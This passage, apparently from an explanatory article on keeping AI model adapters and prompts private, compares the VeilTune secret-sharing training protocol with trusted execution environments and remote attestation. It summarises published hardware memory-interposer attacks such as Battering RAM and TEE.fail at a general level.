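| Task | Ordinary training | VeilTune | Training steps discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 86.7% | 86.4% | About 10% |
| Business reviews, positive or negative | 92.0% | 90.3% | About 50% |
| News topics | 87.6% | 87.0% | About 40% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 66.5% | 65.0% | About 40% |

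VeilTune discards some training steps because of a shortcut in its arithmetic. After each multiplication, the machines round their shares separately, which reduces traffic but occasionally produces an enormous error. VeilTune checks for gradients that are far too large and multiplies the whole update by a hidden 0 or 1, so neither side learns which steps were skipped. In one run on the sentence task, keeping the bad steps reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 52.7%, close to the accuracy of guessing.

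Training VeilTune on film reviews took 2.5 hours on a fast local network, compared with 8.8 hours for SecP-Tuning, an earlier protocol. The 3.5-fold speed-up is uncertain because the SecP-Tuning time was measured on different hardware. The reduction in traffic, from 14.2 TB to 3.9 TB for each side, is a fairer comparison. VeilTune was also 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average, although SecP-Tuning did better on film reviews.

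Even 3.9 TB is a lot of data for 32 short reviews. The same training took 27.7 hours on a simulated internet connection of 200 megabits per second. These figures leave out the dealer's random numbers, which add about 1 TB for each side.

VeilTune would not suit a designer who wants to hand most of the computation to a provider. Each machine multiplies its own shares by the base weights, so the designer's machine would do about as much work as the server. In the tests, each side had a data-centre graphics card. The protocol better suits two organisations that each have a secret and a powerful computer.

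A designer could instead send one share to each of two cloud companies and let them do the training. The designer could also act as the dealer, since the base model is public and all the secrets belong to the designer. Privacy would depend on the two companies never combining their shares.

### Letting the server read the data in a sealed area

A trusted execution environment avoids nearly all this extra work. The chip receives encrypted data, decrypts it, and runs the model at close to normal speed. Three features are meant to keep the operator out. The processor isolates the protected program from all other software, including the operating system. It encrypts whatever the program writes to main memory. It can also prove to the designer's device which program it is running, a process called remote attestation.

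In attestation, the chip first calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. It then signs the fingerprint and a new public encryption key with a secret key that only genuine chips of that type should have. The designer's device checks the signature with the chip maker's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of a published, inspected version of the software. If both checks pass, the device encrypts the prompt or adapter with the public key, so only the protected program can decrypt it.

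A matching fingerprint proves only that the expected program is running. A program that saves every prompt to a log would still pass attestation, so someone the designer trusts has to inspect the code.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024, uses this approach for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple promises to delete the data after answering and publishes the server software so that outsiders can inspect it. In *SpinML*, Zhang, Sequeira and Psounis note Apple's assurance that only the user can access the data, but argue that cloud processing still carries a risk of breaches. Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, for its Gemini models in November 2025.

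At launch, both services ran the company's own models for its features, and neither let users add a private adapter. A designer can get closer to that by renting a confidential GPU, a graphics card with similar protections, which Nvidia introduced with its H100. The customer chooses the software, so the designer could load an open image model and a private adapter, and tune the adapter there too.

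This arrangement could also work with a closed model. The provider would load its weights into the sealed area, the designer would send an encrypted adapter, and attestation would assure both that the program keeps the weights from the designer and the adapter from the provider. This would protect both sides better than any of the splits in the earlier sections, but it depends on the hardware preventing the data center's owner from reading what is in the sealed area.

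### Attacks on the memory

In autumn 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could cheaply defeat some of these protections by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory.

Battering RAM, an attack by a team that included KU Leuven researchers, uses a board that costs about $50. The board behaves normally while the server starts up, then secretly redirects the processor's requests to other memory addresses. The attack exposed protected data on Intel chips and broke attestation on AMD chips that use DDR4, an older type of memory. Installing the board requires only brief physical access to the server.

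TEE.fail, by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix, extended this kind of attack to newer DDR5 memory with less than $1,000 of equipment. It works because the chips always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an attacker who records the memory traffic can recognise repeated values and gradually work out secret keys.

The researchers recovered attestation keys, which let a server sign a false statement that it is running the approved program in a sealed area. They showed that an attacker could also use these keys to make a system with an Nvidia card appear protected when it was not. The designer's device would find a valid signature and a matching fingerprint, then send the adapter to a machine that the operator could read.

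Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks. That may be reasonable for a company worried about hackers or other customers on the same server, but it is less reassuring for a designer worried about the provider, whose staff can open the machine.

Neither team demonstrated its attack on Apple's servers, which use Apple's own chips. Apple says it photographs each server's components in detail before sealing the case and arming a tamper switch. These steps make it harder for a technician or thief to add an interposer unnoticed, but the designer must still trust Apple to carry out the checks.
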